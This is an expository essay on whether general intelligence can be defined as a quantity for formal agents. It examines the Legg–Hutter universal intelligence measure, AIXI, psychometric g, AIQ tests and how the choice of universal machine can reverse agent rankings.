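# Is General Intelligence a Well-Defined Quantity for Formal Models of Agents?

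## What would make general intelligence a well-defined quantity

General intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to do well at many different tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the agent for. Since the early 2000s, several researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to express it as a number. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses definitions from psychologists and computer scientists into the statement that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then turns that statement into a formula that gives every possible agent a score. A separate question is whether one agent can be more generally intelligent than another as a matter of fact, or only relative to a chosen scoring rule.

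Prominent researchers disagree about whether "general intelligence" means anything. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase for human intelligence, which is itself highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but held that a general architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis is describing a yes-or-no property. Two systems could both have it and still differ enormously in what they learn in an afternoon, so ranking agents requires a quantity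 instead.

### Three standards

A measure of intelligence is *definite* if every agent has a value once the conventions are stated. It is *invariant* if agents keep the same order when arbitrary conventions change. It is *informative* if an agent's value predicts its success on tasks that weren't used to measure it.

Length meets all three standards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, "longer than" among rods corresponds to "bigger than" among numbers, and multiplying by 2.54 to convert inches to centimetres loses no information. The longer of two ladders in feet is also the longer in metres, and a ladder's length predicts which windows it will reach. Some numerical comparisons depend on the scale. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two objects are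 at 140 and 86, so the conversion preserves their order but changes the ratio. Invariance as defined here requires only that the order be preserved.

A decathlon score falls short even of that. A table converts each athlete's ten marks into points, and the total decides the placing. Officials scored the 1984 Olympic decathlon with tables from 1962, which were replaced in 1985. Olympedia's *Decathlon, Men* lists the results under both. Peter Hadfield of Australia beat Weng Kangqiang of China by 7683 points to 7662 on the old tables, but the same performances would put him behind Weng on the new ones, by 7633 to 7662. Tim Bright of the United States has 7862 on both, yet would rise from twelfth to tenth because two men above him lose points. The winner, Daley Thompson, is first on both, so the choice of table matters most where the contest was close. An athlete who has a better mark than another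 in all ten events will score higher on any table that awards more points for better marks.

People can argue about which conventions are arbitrary. The choice between metres and feet is arbitrary, but an athletics official might well have a reason to think one points table fairer than another. So a defender of an intelligence measure can meet the demand for invariance either by showing that the ordering is the same under every convention or by giving a good reason for preferring one.

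A quantity can be well defined even if no one can work out its value. Legg and Hutter compare their measure with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though no finite set of tests can establish that a given sequence satisfies it.

How informative a test score is depends on the agents as well as the test. IQ scores predict academic performance well in people. But Legg and Hutter point out that a machine could consist of separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, earn a respectable IQ, and be nearly useless for anything else. The machine's score would be definite, but it would not predict what the same score predicts in a child.

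### The g factor and human-level AI

Psychologists already use the term general intelligence for a quantity they measure. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026) reviews the evidence since then in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The correlations between mental tests are overwhelmingly positive, and one statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. The *g* factors from independently built test batteries correlate with one another above 0.95, and *g* predicts educational attainment and job performance. Among humans, *g* therefore meets all three standards rather well.

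However, *g* describes how differences among people correlate across tests, so a single agent considered alone has no *g*. If everyone's score on every test rose by twenty points, the correlations would stay the same, although everyone had improved. The correlations also do not establish that a single mental capacity produces them. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity ("psychometric *g*") from its supposed cause ("psychological *g*"), and notes that positive correlations also arise if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many separate processes, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916.

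Krakauer also applied the psychologists' method to language models, using the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. On a battery of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics and programming, the leading factor explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards. If that percentage measures generality, the models became less general as they got better at the tests. The later group contains only four models, too few to confirm the shift statistically. Whatever further data show, the correlation between abilities and the level of those abilities can in principle move in opposite directions.

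"General intelligence" in machines often means matching a human being. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) breaks human cognition into broad and narrow abilities and gives each AI system a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent signifies artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ too much from one another to serve as a standard, and that they fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison, not a property of problem-solving itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also denies that a definition centred on humans can be general.

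I doubt that comparing general intelligence to length does much to show that it is well defined. The argument is that any measure needs a standard, and that nobody thought length was unreal even though the metre was for decades the length of a particular metal bar.

Rods already had an order by length before the standard metre bar set a unit for it. Using a human profile as the standard for general intelligence does more than set a unit, because the profile determines which abilities count and how much each one counts, as a points table does.

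Formal theories of agents aim at competence across environments, and they specify the environments without mentioning people.

### Agents, environments and value

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats without end. An *agent* is a rule that maps everything seen and done so far to the next action. An *environment* is a rule that maps the history of actions to the next observation and reward, possibly with some randomness. These definitions don't specify how either one works internally, so a person pressing buttons counts as an agent. The reward is the only way to give the agent a goal. Since the reward rule is part of the environment, a complete description of an environment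 also describes a task.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Each round, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads: 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns an average of 0.5 a round, while one that always guesses 2 earns 0.25. If each coin instead lands heads 90 percent of the time, two heads come up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and exactly one head with probability 0.18, so 2 is the better guess.

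To compare agents over a whole history one has to decide how much later rewards count. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which each further round of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. The *value* of an agent in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive rounds. An agent that expects 0.5 in every round has a value of 0.5 whatever γ is. For an agent that learns, γ matters. Take one that guesses 1 for ten rounds and then switches to 2 for good if at least 15 of the 20 coins so far have landed heads. With γ = 0.99 the values are as follows.

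| Agent | Fair coins | Biased coins | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Always guesses 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Learns, then may switch | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The learner has the best average when the two environments are weighted equally, as one would hope from a measure of general ability. But if the biased coins get more than about 79 percent of the weight, the agent that always guesses 2 scores higher than the learner. Changing the discount factor can also put the learner behind. With γ = 0.9, the first ten rounds carry about 65 percent of the total weight, the learner's value with biased coins drops to 0.40, and its equally weighted average falls to 0.45, below the 0.53 of an agent that learns nothing.

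Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no discount parameter to set. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward over all time cannot exceed 1, and they do not discount rewards. Each environment instead determines how much early success is worth. The definition still requires a choice of weights on environments.

### Programs, simplicity and priors

There are infinitely many environments, and equal weights on all of them would add up to either infinity or zero, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and motivate this with a familiar kind of test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Both answers fit the data, but people reject 58 because its rule is needlessly complicated.

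Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, discuss two old pieces of advice about such cases. Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and William of Ockham recommended keeping the simplest. One can follow both to a degree by keeping every explanation that fits and giving the simpler ones more weight. A weighting adopted before seeing the data is a *prior*. In the coin game, a player who starts out thinking fair and biased coins equally likely, and then sees two heads, should put the probability of biased coins at 76 percent. A player who started at 1 percent should now be at about 3 percent. The two players have seen the same evidence and will eventually agree, but so far their estimates differ mainly because of their priors.

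*Kolmogorov complexity* measures how simple an object is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a given *universal machine*. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, as a laptop with an emulator can run games for an old console. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the results themselves. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, but it has a definite value once the machine is specified.

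Environments have a complexity too, if a program can calculate their probabilities. The game with fair coins needs only a short program, but a coin whose bias is a number with a thousand irregular digits needs a much longer one, because the program has to contain the digits. A *universal prior* gives every computable environment a positive weight, usually a larger one if its program is short. In the standard version, each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, uses such weights to mix the forecasts of all programs that could have produced the data. The Legg–Hutter score uses them to average an agent's value over all computable environments.

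All of this depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are many. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) follows the usual practice of fixing one as the reference machine and noting that the choice affects complexity only up to an additive constant. This is the *invariance theorem*: for any two universal machines, there is a number c such that any object's complexity on the two machines differs by at most c bits.

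To prove this, let A and B be the two machines. Since B is universal, some program makes it simulate A. Putting this program in front of the shortest A-program for an object gives a B-program for the same object. The object's complexity on B therefore exceeds its complexity on A by at most the length of the simulation program, which is the same for every object. Exchanging A and B gives a bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two simulation programs.

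Suppose c is 1,000 bits. An object with a complexity of a million bits on A then has a complexity between 999,000 and 1,001,000 bits on B, a difference of at most a tenth of a percent. But if two objects have complexities of 20 and 50 bits on A, the theorem allows the opposite order on B. Short programs carry most of the weight in a universal prior, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine.

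## The Legg–Hutter measure and the agent AIXI

Legg and Hutter turn their informal definition into a formula phrase by phrase. They define an agent's "ability to achieve goals" in an environment as its value in that environment. "A wide range of environments" takes more work to formalize, because it requires a set of environments and a way to combine the agent's results across them.

Legg and Hutter wanted the set of environments to be as large as possible. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A test that included only ordinary chess would miss that difference. But a set containing every conceivable probability rule would include environments with no finite description. No computer could run these as a test, and most would have too little structure for an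 agent to learn anything. So Legg and Hutter settled on the computable environments, which can involve chance as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. Some critics think the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, and that even if physicists found one, computable approximations would still be very accurate in a wide range of situations.

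The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity on a chosen universal machine, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight in the standard universal prior. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

The sum has infinitely many terms but cannot exceed 1, because no value is greater than 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because no complete program for the universal machine is the beginning of another, just as no phone number is the beginning of another. If you produce a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 5-bit program comes up with probability 1/32, which is also the weight of an environment with a complexity of 5 bits. No series of tosses can produce two different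 programs, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and Hibbard (2008) uses it in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* to show that every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents to compare.

| Environment | Weight | Value of A | Value of B | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
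|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2250 | 0.1250 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.0281 |
| Score | | | | 0.2875 | 0.2531 |

Agent B does better in two of the three environments and has the higher plain average, 0.73 against 0.57. Agent A has the higher score because the 2-bit environment has 62 percent of the total weight. B's lead of 0.5 in the 5-bit environment adds only 0.016 to its score, while A's lead of 0.4 in the 2-bit environment adds 0.1.

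### AIXI

Hutter had described the agent with the highest possible score earlier, in 2001. He called it AIXI, and it extends Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction to an agent that acts.

*Solomonoff induction* predicts how a sequence will continue. It takes every program whose output begins with the data so far, gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and adds up the weights of the programs that output each possible next symbol. Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit: a 5-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever, and an 8-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If it is 0, the 8-bit program no longer fits. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data, and no algorithm can identify them all.

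Unlike a predictor's guesses, an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so AIXI mixes environments instead of sequences. It starts with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) on each environment μ. After every round, it multiplies that weight by the probability that μ assigned to the latest observation and reward, given the actions so far. To choose an action, it works through every possible action, every possible response, every possible next action, and so on, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

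The coin game from the previous section shows how the weights change. Suppose only two environments are possible, fair coins and coins that land heads 90 percent of the time, and the program for the biased coins is four bits longer. The fair coins then start with 16 times the weight, so the probability that the coins are biased is 6 percent. If the first toss gives two heads, this probability rises to 17 percent, and guessing 1 is still best. If the second toss also gives two heads, the probability rises to 40 percent. Guessing 2 now has an expected reward of 0.47, compared with 0.37 for guessing 1, so the agent switches.

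The agent's guesses don't affect the coins, so it only has to pick the best guess for the current round. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent has to plan. At the bottom of a playground slide, it can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it always slides down in the next round and earns 16 times what it would earn by resting in that round. Rewards halve every round, but climbing and then sliding still earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only its next reward climbs only by accident.

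No agent can score higher than AIXI, provided that AIXI uses the same universal machine as the score. Suppose we draw an environment at random, with probability equal to its weight, and put an agent in it without saying which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the agent gets no reward with the remaining probability.) The agent's expected reward is the sum of weight times value, which is its Legg–Hutter score. AIXI chooses its actions to maximise this expected reward. Its top score is not independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

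No computer can run AIXI. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), no algorithm can even find a policy that comes within a small fixed margin of the best. As usually defined, AIXI is also not *limit computable*, meaning that no program could keep revising its guess about AIXI's next action and be sure of eventually settling on the right one. One obstacle is that it is hard to establish when two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts a small margin of error and uses a different definition of value over an infinite future is limit computable.

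### How the measure ranks simple agents

Legg and Hutter argue that their measure ranks familiar kinds of agent sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even simple patterns. Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess superbly but can't do anything else, and the measure gives chess little weight because the program that specifies the game is long.

A basic learning agent beats both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, takes the action that looks best 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This agent fails in an environment that gives a reward only when an action differs from the one before. A second learner, whose table covers the last two rounds, succeeds there but fails on the slide. An agent that also maximises the sum of the next two rewards will climb the slide. Legg and Hutter rank each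 learner above the one before, with AIXI at the top.

These arguments are not backed by calculations, and one step is doubtful. An agent whose table covers two rounds can recognise more patterns than one whose table covers a single round, but it needs experience to fill many more entries. It can therefore learn simple patterns more slowly, which may reduce its reward wherever the early rounds matter. Legg and Hutter say only that the more flexible agent does better "in general", and they acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two complex agents has the higher score. They don't know how a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they suggest that some machine learning algorithms might score higher than people.

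All these rankings assume a particular universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much switching machines can change an environment's weight, but even a small change can reorder two agents. If the 2-bit environment in the table above needed one more bit, B would lead by 0.191 to 0.175. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and thought that the order of their simple agents was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine". They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, but had no elegant way to choose one machine. Hibbard later proved that a suitable machine can make the score depend almost entirely on any one environment, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

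### A practical test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by sampling and called the estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. As the universal machine they used BF, a programming language with eight symbols for operations such as moving a pointer or adding one to a memory cell. They generated programs by drawing symbols at random until an end symbol came up. Long programs are rare under this procedure, so a plain average of an agent's results favours short ones without requiring anyone to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. This saves a lot of computation. In the C-test, an earlier intelligence test that asks for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took over 2 trillion program runs.

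In each round, the program read the agent's past actions and wrote a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read or to write, or that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program twice, once with all the rewards negated, which gives a random agent an expected score of zero.

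Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random. The next simplest, Freq, tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations. Q(0), Q(λ), and HLQ(λ) use versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. The last agent was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. Legg and Veness searched for the best settings for each agent and used 10,000 sampled programs per test, except with MC-AIXI, which takes much longer to run.

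Over 100,000 rounds the agents ranked as expected, from lowest to highest score: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. With fewer rounds the learning agents all scored lower, and the order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI no longer ranked first. MC-AIXI has the richest model of the world and takes the longest to learn it. Attempts to make it score as well in short runs failed. So even in this small group, which agent is the most intelligent depends on how long the test lasts.

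The order was much less sensitive to changes in the machine. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, gave observations more cells, swapped the positions of observation and reward, and allowed more computation per round. The results were qualitatively the same each time, although agents needed longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. Legg and Veness were encouraged that BF was the first machine they had tried, but it was also the only one, and their changes to it were all small.

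Vadinský repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). His results matched the originals well for Freq and the three Q-learners, but differed for MC-AIXI. Varying the observations again made no qualitative difference, but varying the number of actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. He concluded that the test seems reliable but depends on the universal machine and is sensitive to its settings. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2024), Vadinský and Zeman ran the test on two deep reinforcement learning methods and compared them with Q-learning. All reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed widely after short training.

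None of these experiments measured whether AIQ predicts success at anything other than random BF programs, and a related test gives some reason to doubt that it does. Legg and Veness describe work by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who tested people and machines in small environments with three, six or nine states and random transitions. People did no better than a simple, table-based form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of those environments suited algorithms more than people. If so, the choice of environments explains why people scored no higher, and the scores are weak evidence of what either could do elsewhere.

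### Should simple environments count most?

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate that about 16 environments, with complexities of up to 4 bits, would carry some 95 percent of the weight. An agent that was not very good at these simple environments would score badly even if it excelled in complex ones. The estimate assumes a machine on which programs can be as short as one bit. In the AIQ test, where the shortest programs often failed the entry conditions, just under 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. At 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The degree of concentration therefore varies, but Hibbard points out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. This holds for any set of weights with a finite total.

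Many simple environments also do not distinguish between agents. An environment that always gives the same reward is likely to have a short program, and every agent has the same value in it. Testing agents in such an environment wastes time but doesn't change their ranking, because it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

A deeper problem is that an environment with a long program need not be difficult. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine an environment in which a complicated region opens only after one particular sequence of actions. If the sequence consists of ten choices between two actions, an agent that acts at random has one chance in 1,024 of ever finding the region. The environment looks simple to any agent that doesn't find it. Legg and Hutter had anticipated the general point with an environment that is full of intricate relationships but gives the maximum reward whatever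 the agent does. They still weight by complexity because they want a test that gives agents credit, on average, for using Occam's razor. The razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works, not to how hard it is to earn reward there.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player says yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think the player who was shot made the more intelligent choice, and that a good test should therefore give such surprises little weight.

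Hibbard objects that this confuses questions with answers. Preferring shorter programs makes sense in Solomonoff induction, where programs are candidate answers, but in the Legg–Hutter score they are the test questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. He allows that one may want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur, and random coin tosses are more likely to produce short programs.

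The two sides want the weights for different purposes. If the weights are the probabilities of meeting each environment, the score is the agent's expected success, and a rare environment should count for little however hard it is. An examiner, by contrast, often gives most of the marks to hard questions, because those separate the best candidates. Legg and Hutter's game supports using probabilities, but only for someone who already believes that simple environments are more probable. Hibbard instead proposes setting lower and upper limits on the size of environments, which leaves finitely many and allows complex ones to count for more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it is unclear where to put the lower limit, and that without simple environments the test can't assess weak agents.

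Giving more weight to early rewards raises a similar difficulty. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and the agent should press the matching button. A correct press is worth 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total stays within Legg and Hutter's limit of 1. A robot that always presses the same button has a value of 0.333. An agent that presses at random for ten rounds, then works out the rule and makes no more mistakes, has a value of 0.334. Hibbard writes that lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good actions in very difficult ones.

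Legg and Hutter regard speed of learning as part of intelligence, since an agent with unlimited time could succeed by trying one option after another. Their set also contains environments that give rewards late. But a limit on total reward means that every environment has to stop giving rewards or give smaller and smaller ones, and the schedule that halves the reward each round has a very short program. Legg and Veness dropped the limit from their test because they could not know whether a random program would respect it. Instead, they fixed the number of rounds and counted them all equally. They considered discounting, but it would have given the least weight to the later rounds, when an agent has learnt the most.

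The economists Dominitz and Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they welcome judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments. But they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They take physics and biology to suggest that simple and complex things coexist, as particles and galaxies do. They also criticise scientists who use the razor to pick a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence.

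Two of these complaints don't apply to the Legg–Hutter measure. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly once the reference machine is fixed, and a universal prior keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. The complaint about foundations is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter say that preferring the simplest hypothesis is "generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do", and that IQ tests assume it. That is evidence about what people call intelligent, but it doesn't show that an agent with this preference will succeed in the environments it meets.

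Some bias towards simplicity is unavoidable, because weights on infinitely many environments can have a finite total only if they approach zero as complexity grows. But the weights need not halve with every bit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention weights that decline very slowly, and weights that are equal up to some complexity and then decline. If all three environments in the earlier example had equal weight, B would rank above A.

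## How the choice of universal machine changes the ranking

The invariance theorem limits how many bits a change of machine can add to a program, but the Legg–Hutter score halves an environment's weight with every extra bit of complexity. Adding ten bits divides the weight by about a thousand, and adding 100 bits, roughly a dozen typed characters, divides it by about 10^30. If the program that lets one machine simulate another takes up a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the theorem allows an environment's weight to differ between the two machines by a factor of more than 10^2400.

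Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that their theorems are true on every universal machine. The order of two agents' scores, however, can depend on the machine. In the previous section's example of two agents and three environments, another machine could have a short program for the environment that needed a long one before, and a long program for the environment that needed a short one.

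| Complexity before | Complexity now | Weight now | Value of A | Value of B | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0281 | 0.0156 |
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 |
| 5 bits | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1000 | 0.2250 |
| Score | | | | | 0.1781 | 0.3406 |

A led B by 0.288 to 0.253 before the change of machine, and B now leads by 0.341 to 0.178. No complexity has changed by more than three bits, and both agents behave exactly as before.

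The theorem guarantees some rankings, though very few. If complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, switching machines can shrink each of A's weighted leads by a factor of at most 2^c and enlarge each of B's by at most the same factor. A is therefore sure to stay ahead if its weighted leads add up to more than 4^c times B's. On the original machine, A's single lead was worth 0.100 and B's two leads totaled 0.066, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio would have to exceed 4 to be safe against a difference of one bit, and 10^60 to be safe against a difference of 100 bits.

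### A machine that favours one environment

The choice of universal machine can reverse large differences in score as well as small ones, because it can make every agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. Hibbard proved that for any computable environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score is half the agent's value in μ, plus a total of between 0 and ε from all other environments.

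To construct the machine, start with an ordinary universal machine and choose a whole number n so large that 2^(−n) is less than ε. The new machine follows three rules:

- If the program is the single bit 1, run the environment μ.
- If the program starts with at least one and at most n zeros, followed by a 1, run forever without any output.
- If the program starts with n + 1 zeros, pass the rest of it to the ordinary machine.

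The third rule makes the new machine universal, since it can run any program of the ordinary machine once n + 1 zeros are put in front of it. The environment μ has a complexity of one bit, so its weight is 1/2. The shortest program for every other environment is n + 1 bits longer than before, which divides the environment's weight by 2^(n+1). The weights on the ordinary machine add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so the new weights of all environments other than μ add up to at most 2^(−(n+1)), which is less than ε. Since values lie between 0 and 1, an agent's score is half its value in μ plus a number between 0 and ε.

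For example, let ε be 0.001. Then n = 10 is large enough, and all environments except μ share a weight of at most 1/2048, or about 0.0005. Let μ be the game with two biased coins, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent that always guesses 2 has a value of 0.81 there, so its score is at least 0.405. The agent that learns from the first ten rounds has a value of 0.74 and a score of about 0.37. The learner would rank lower even if it did extremely well in every other computable environment and the agent that always guesses 2 did terribly in all of them. If μ is instead the game with fair coins, the learner ranks higher, with a score of about 0.25 against 0.125.

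The same method reverses the order of any two agents if each does better than the other in some computable environment. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in one, so this condition holds for every pair of agents whose values differ in at least one such environment. So if two agents have different Legg–Hutter scores on one universal machine, their order is reversed on some other machine.

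AIXI can also score badly when the score uses a different universal machine from its own. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's behaviour for a certain number of rounds and gives AIXI no reward in those rounds, while a rival agent gets the full reward in each. AIXI learns from its failures, but the table already includes what it will do after learning from them. The environment is computable even though AIXI is not, because a program can contain a finite table of AIXI's actions. If the table covers 500 rounds and the discount factor is 0.99, those rounds carry 99.3 percent of the total weight given to rewards. On a machine that gives this environment half the weight and the others almost none, AIXI would score less than 0.004 and the rival more than 0.49.

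### Mixing a chosen environment into the prior

Leike and Hutter use a simpler method. They treat the random draw of an environment, made according to the weights, as part of a single large environment called the *mixture*. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is then its value in the mixture. Leike and Hutter discount rewards and allow a slightly larger set of environments than Legg and Hutter did, so that the set includes the mixture.

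Their first lemma shows that mixing any universal prior that a program can approximate from below with any single environment gives another universal prior. The original prior can keep an arbitrarily small fraction of the weight, because every environment still has a positive weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses a closely related theorem to study a predictor that spreads its weight over universal machines as well as over programs. This produces the same class of priors as before, so someone who averages over machines still has to choose how much each machine counts.

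One example follows from the lemma alone. In the chosen environment, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", which gives a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", which gives 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the weight and an ordinary mixture has the other 0.1 percent, an agent that goes to heaven scores above 0.999 and one that goes to hell scores below 0.001. An agent that starts with the wrong action therefore ranks below one that repeats the right action forever, even if the first agent can do almost anything.

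In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) later restricted this claim to agents that don't randomise. An agent that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin would score about 0.5, which fills the gap. This doesn't make the score any more informative, because 0.5 would reflect only the coin's odds.

### A prior that makes every agent equal

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which counts its rewards for m rounds and ignores later ones. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every program starts with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. If the third extra bit is a 1, for instance, the machine flips the agent's third action. It then runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine, with the scrambled actions as input.

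Every ordinary program now has 2^m versions of equal length, one for each way of scrambling m actions. Suppose m is 1 and a program gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1. Its second version swaps these rewards. Both versions have the same weight, so either action has an expected reward of 0.5. In a longer life, the agent may discover how the machine scrambled its earlier actions, but it can't use this to predict how the next one will be scrambled, because each extra bit is independent of the others. The agent's actions therefore don't affect the probability of any series of observations and rewards.

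All agents therefore have the same score on this machine. Every action has the same expected value for AIXI, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The measure is still well-defined, but it no longer distinguishes AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

If the agent lives longer than m rounds, its later actions matter again, so m must be at least the agent's lifetime. Every program on the machine starts with m scrambling bits, so for a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, each program would have to be at least 1,000 bits long.

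### A prior that makes AIXI obey any rule

The *dogmatic prior* has a more specific effect. It can be built for any agent π whose behaviour a program can compute, such as one that never does anything. It includes an environment that behaves exactly like an ordinary mixture as long as the agent acts as π would, but sends the agent to hell the first time it does anything else. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the punishing environment has 100 times the mixture's weight, or about 99 percent of the total.

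If AIXI uses this prior and keeps acting as π would, both parts of the prior predict the same future, so it can expect to earn what π earns in the ordinary mixture. If it deviates, it earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 0.0099 from the ordinary mixture, which is the mixture's share of the weight times the maximum value of 1. So AIXI acts as π would whenever it expects this to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology, here the policy π.

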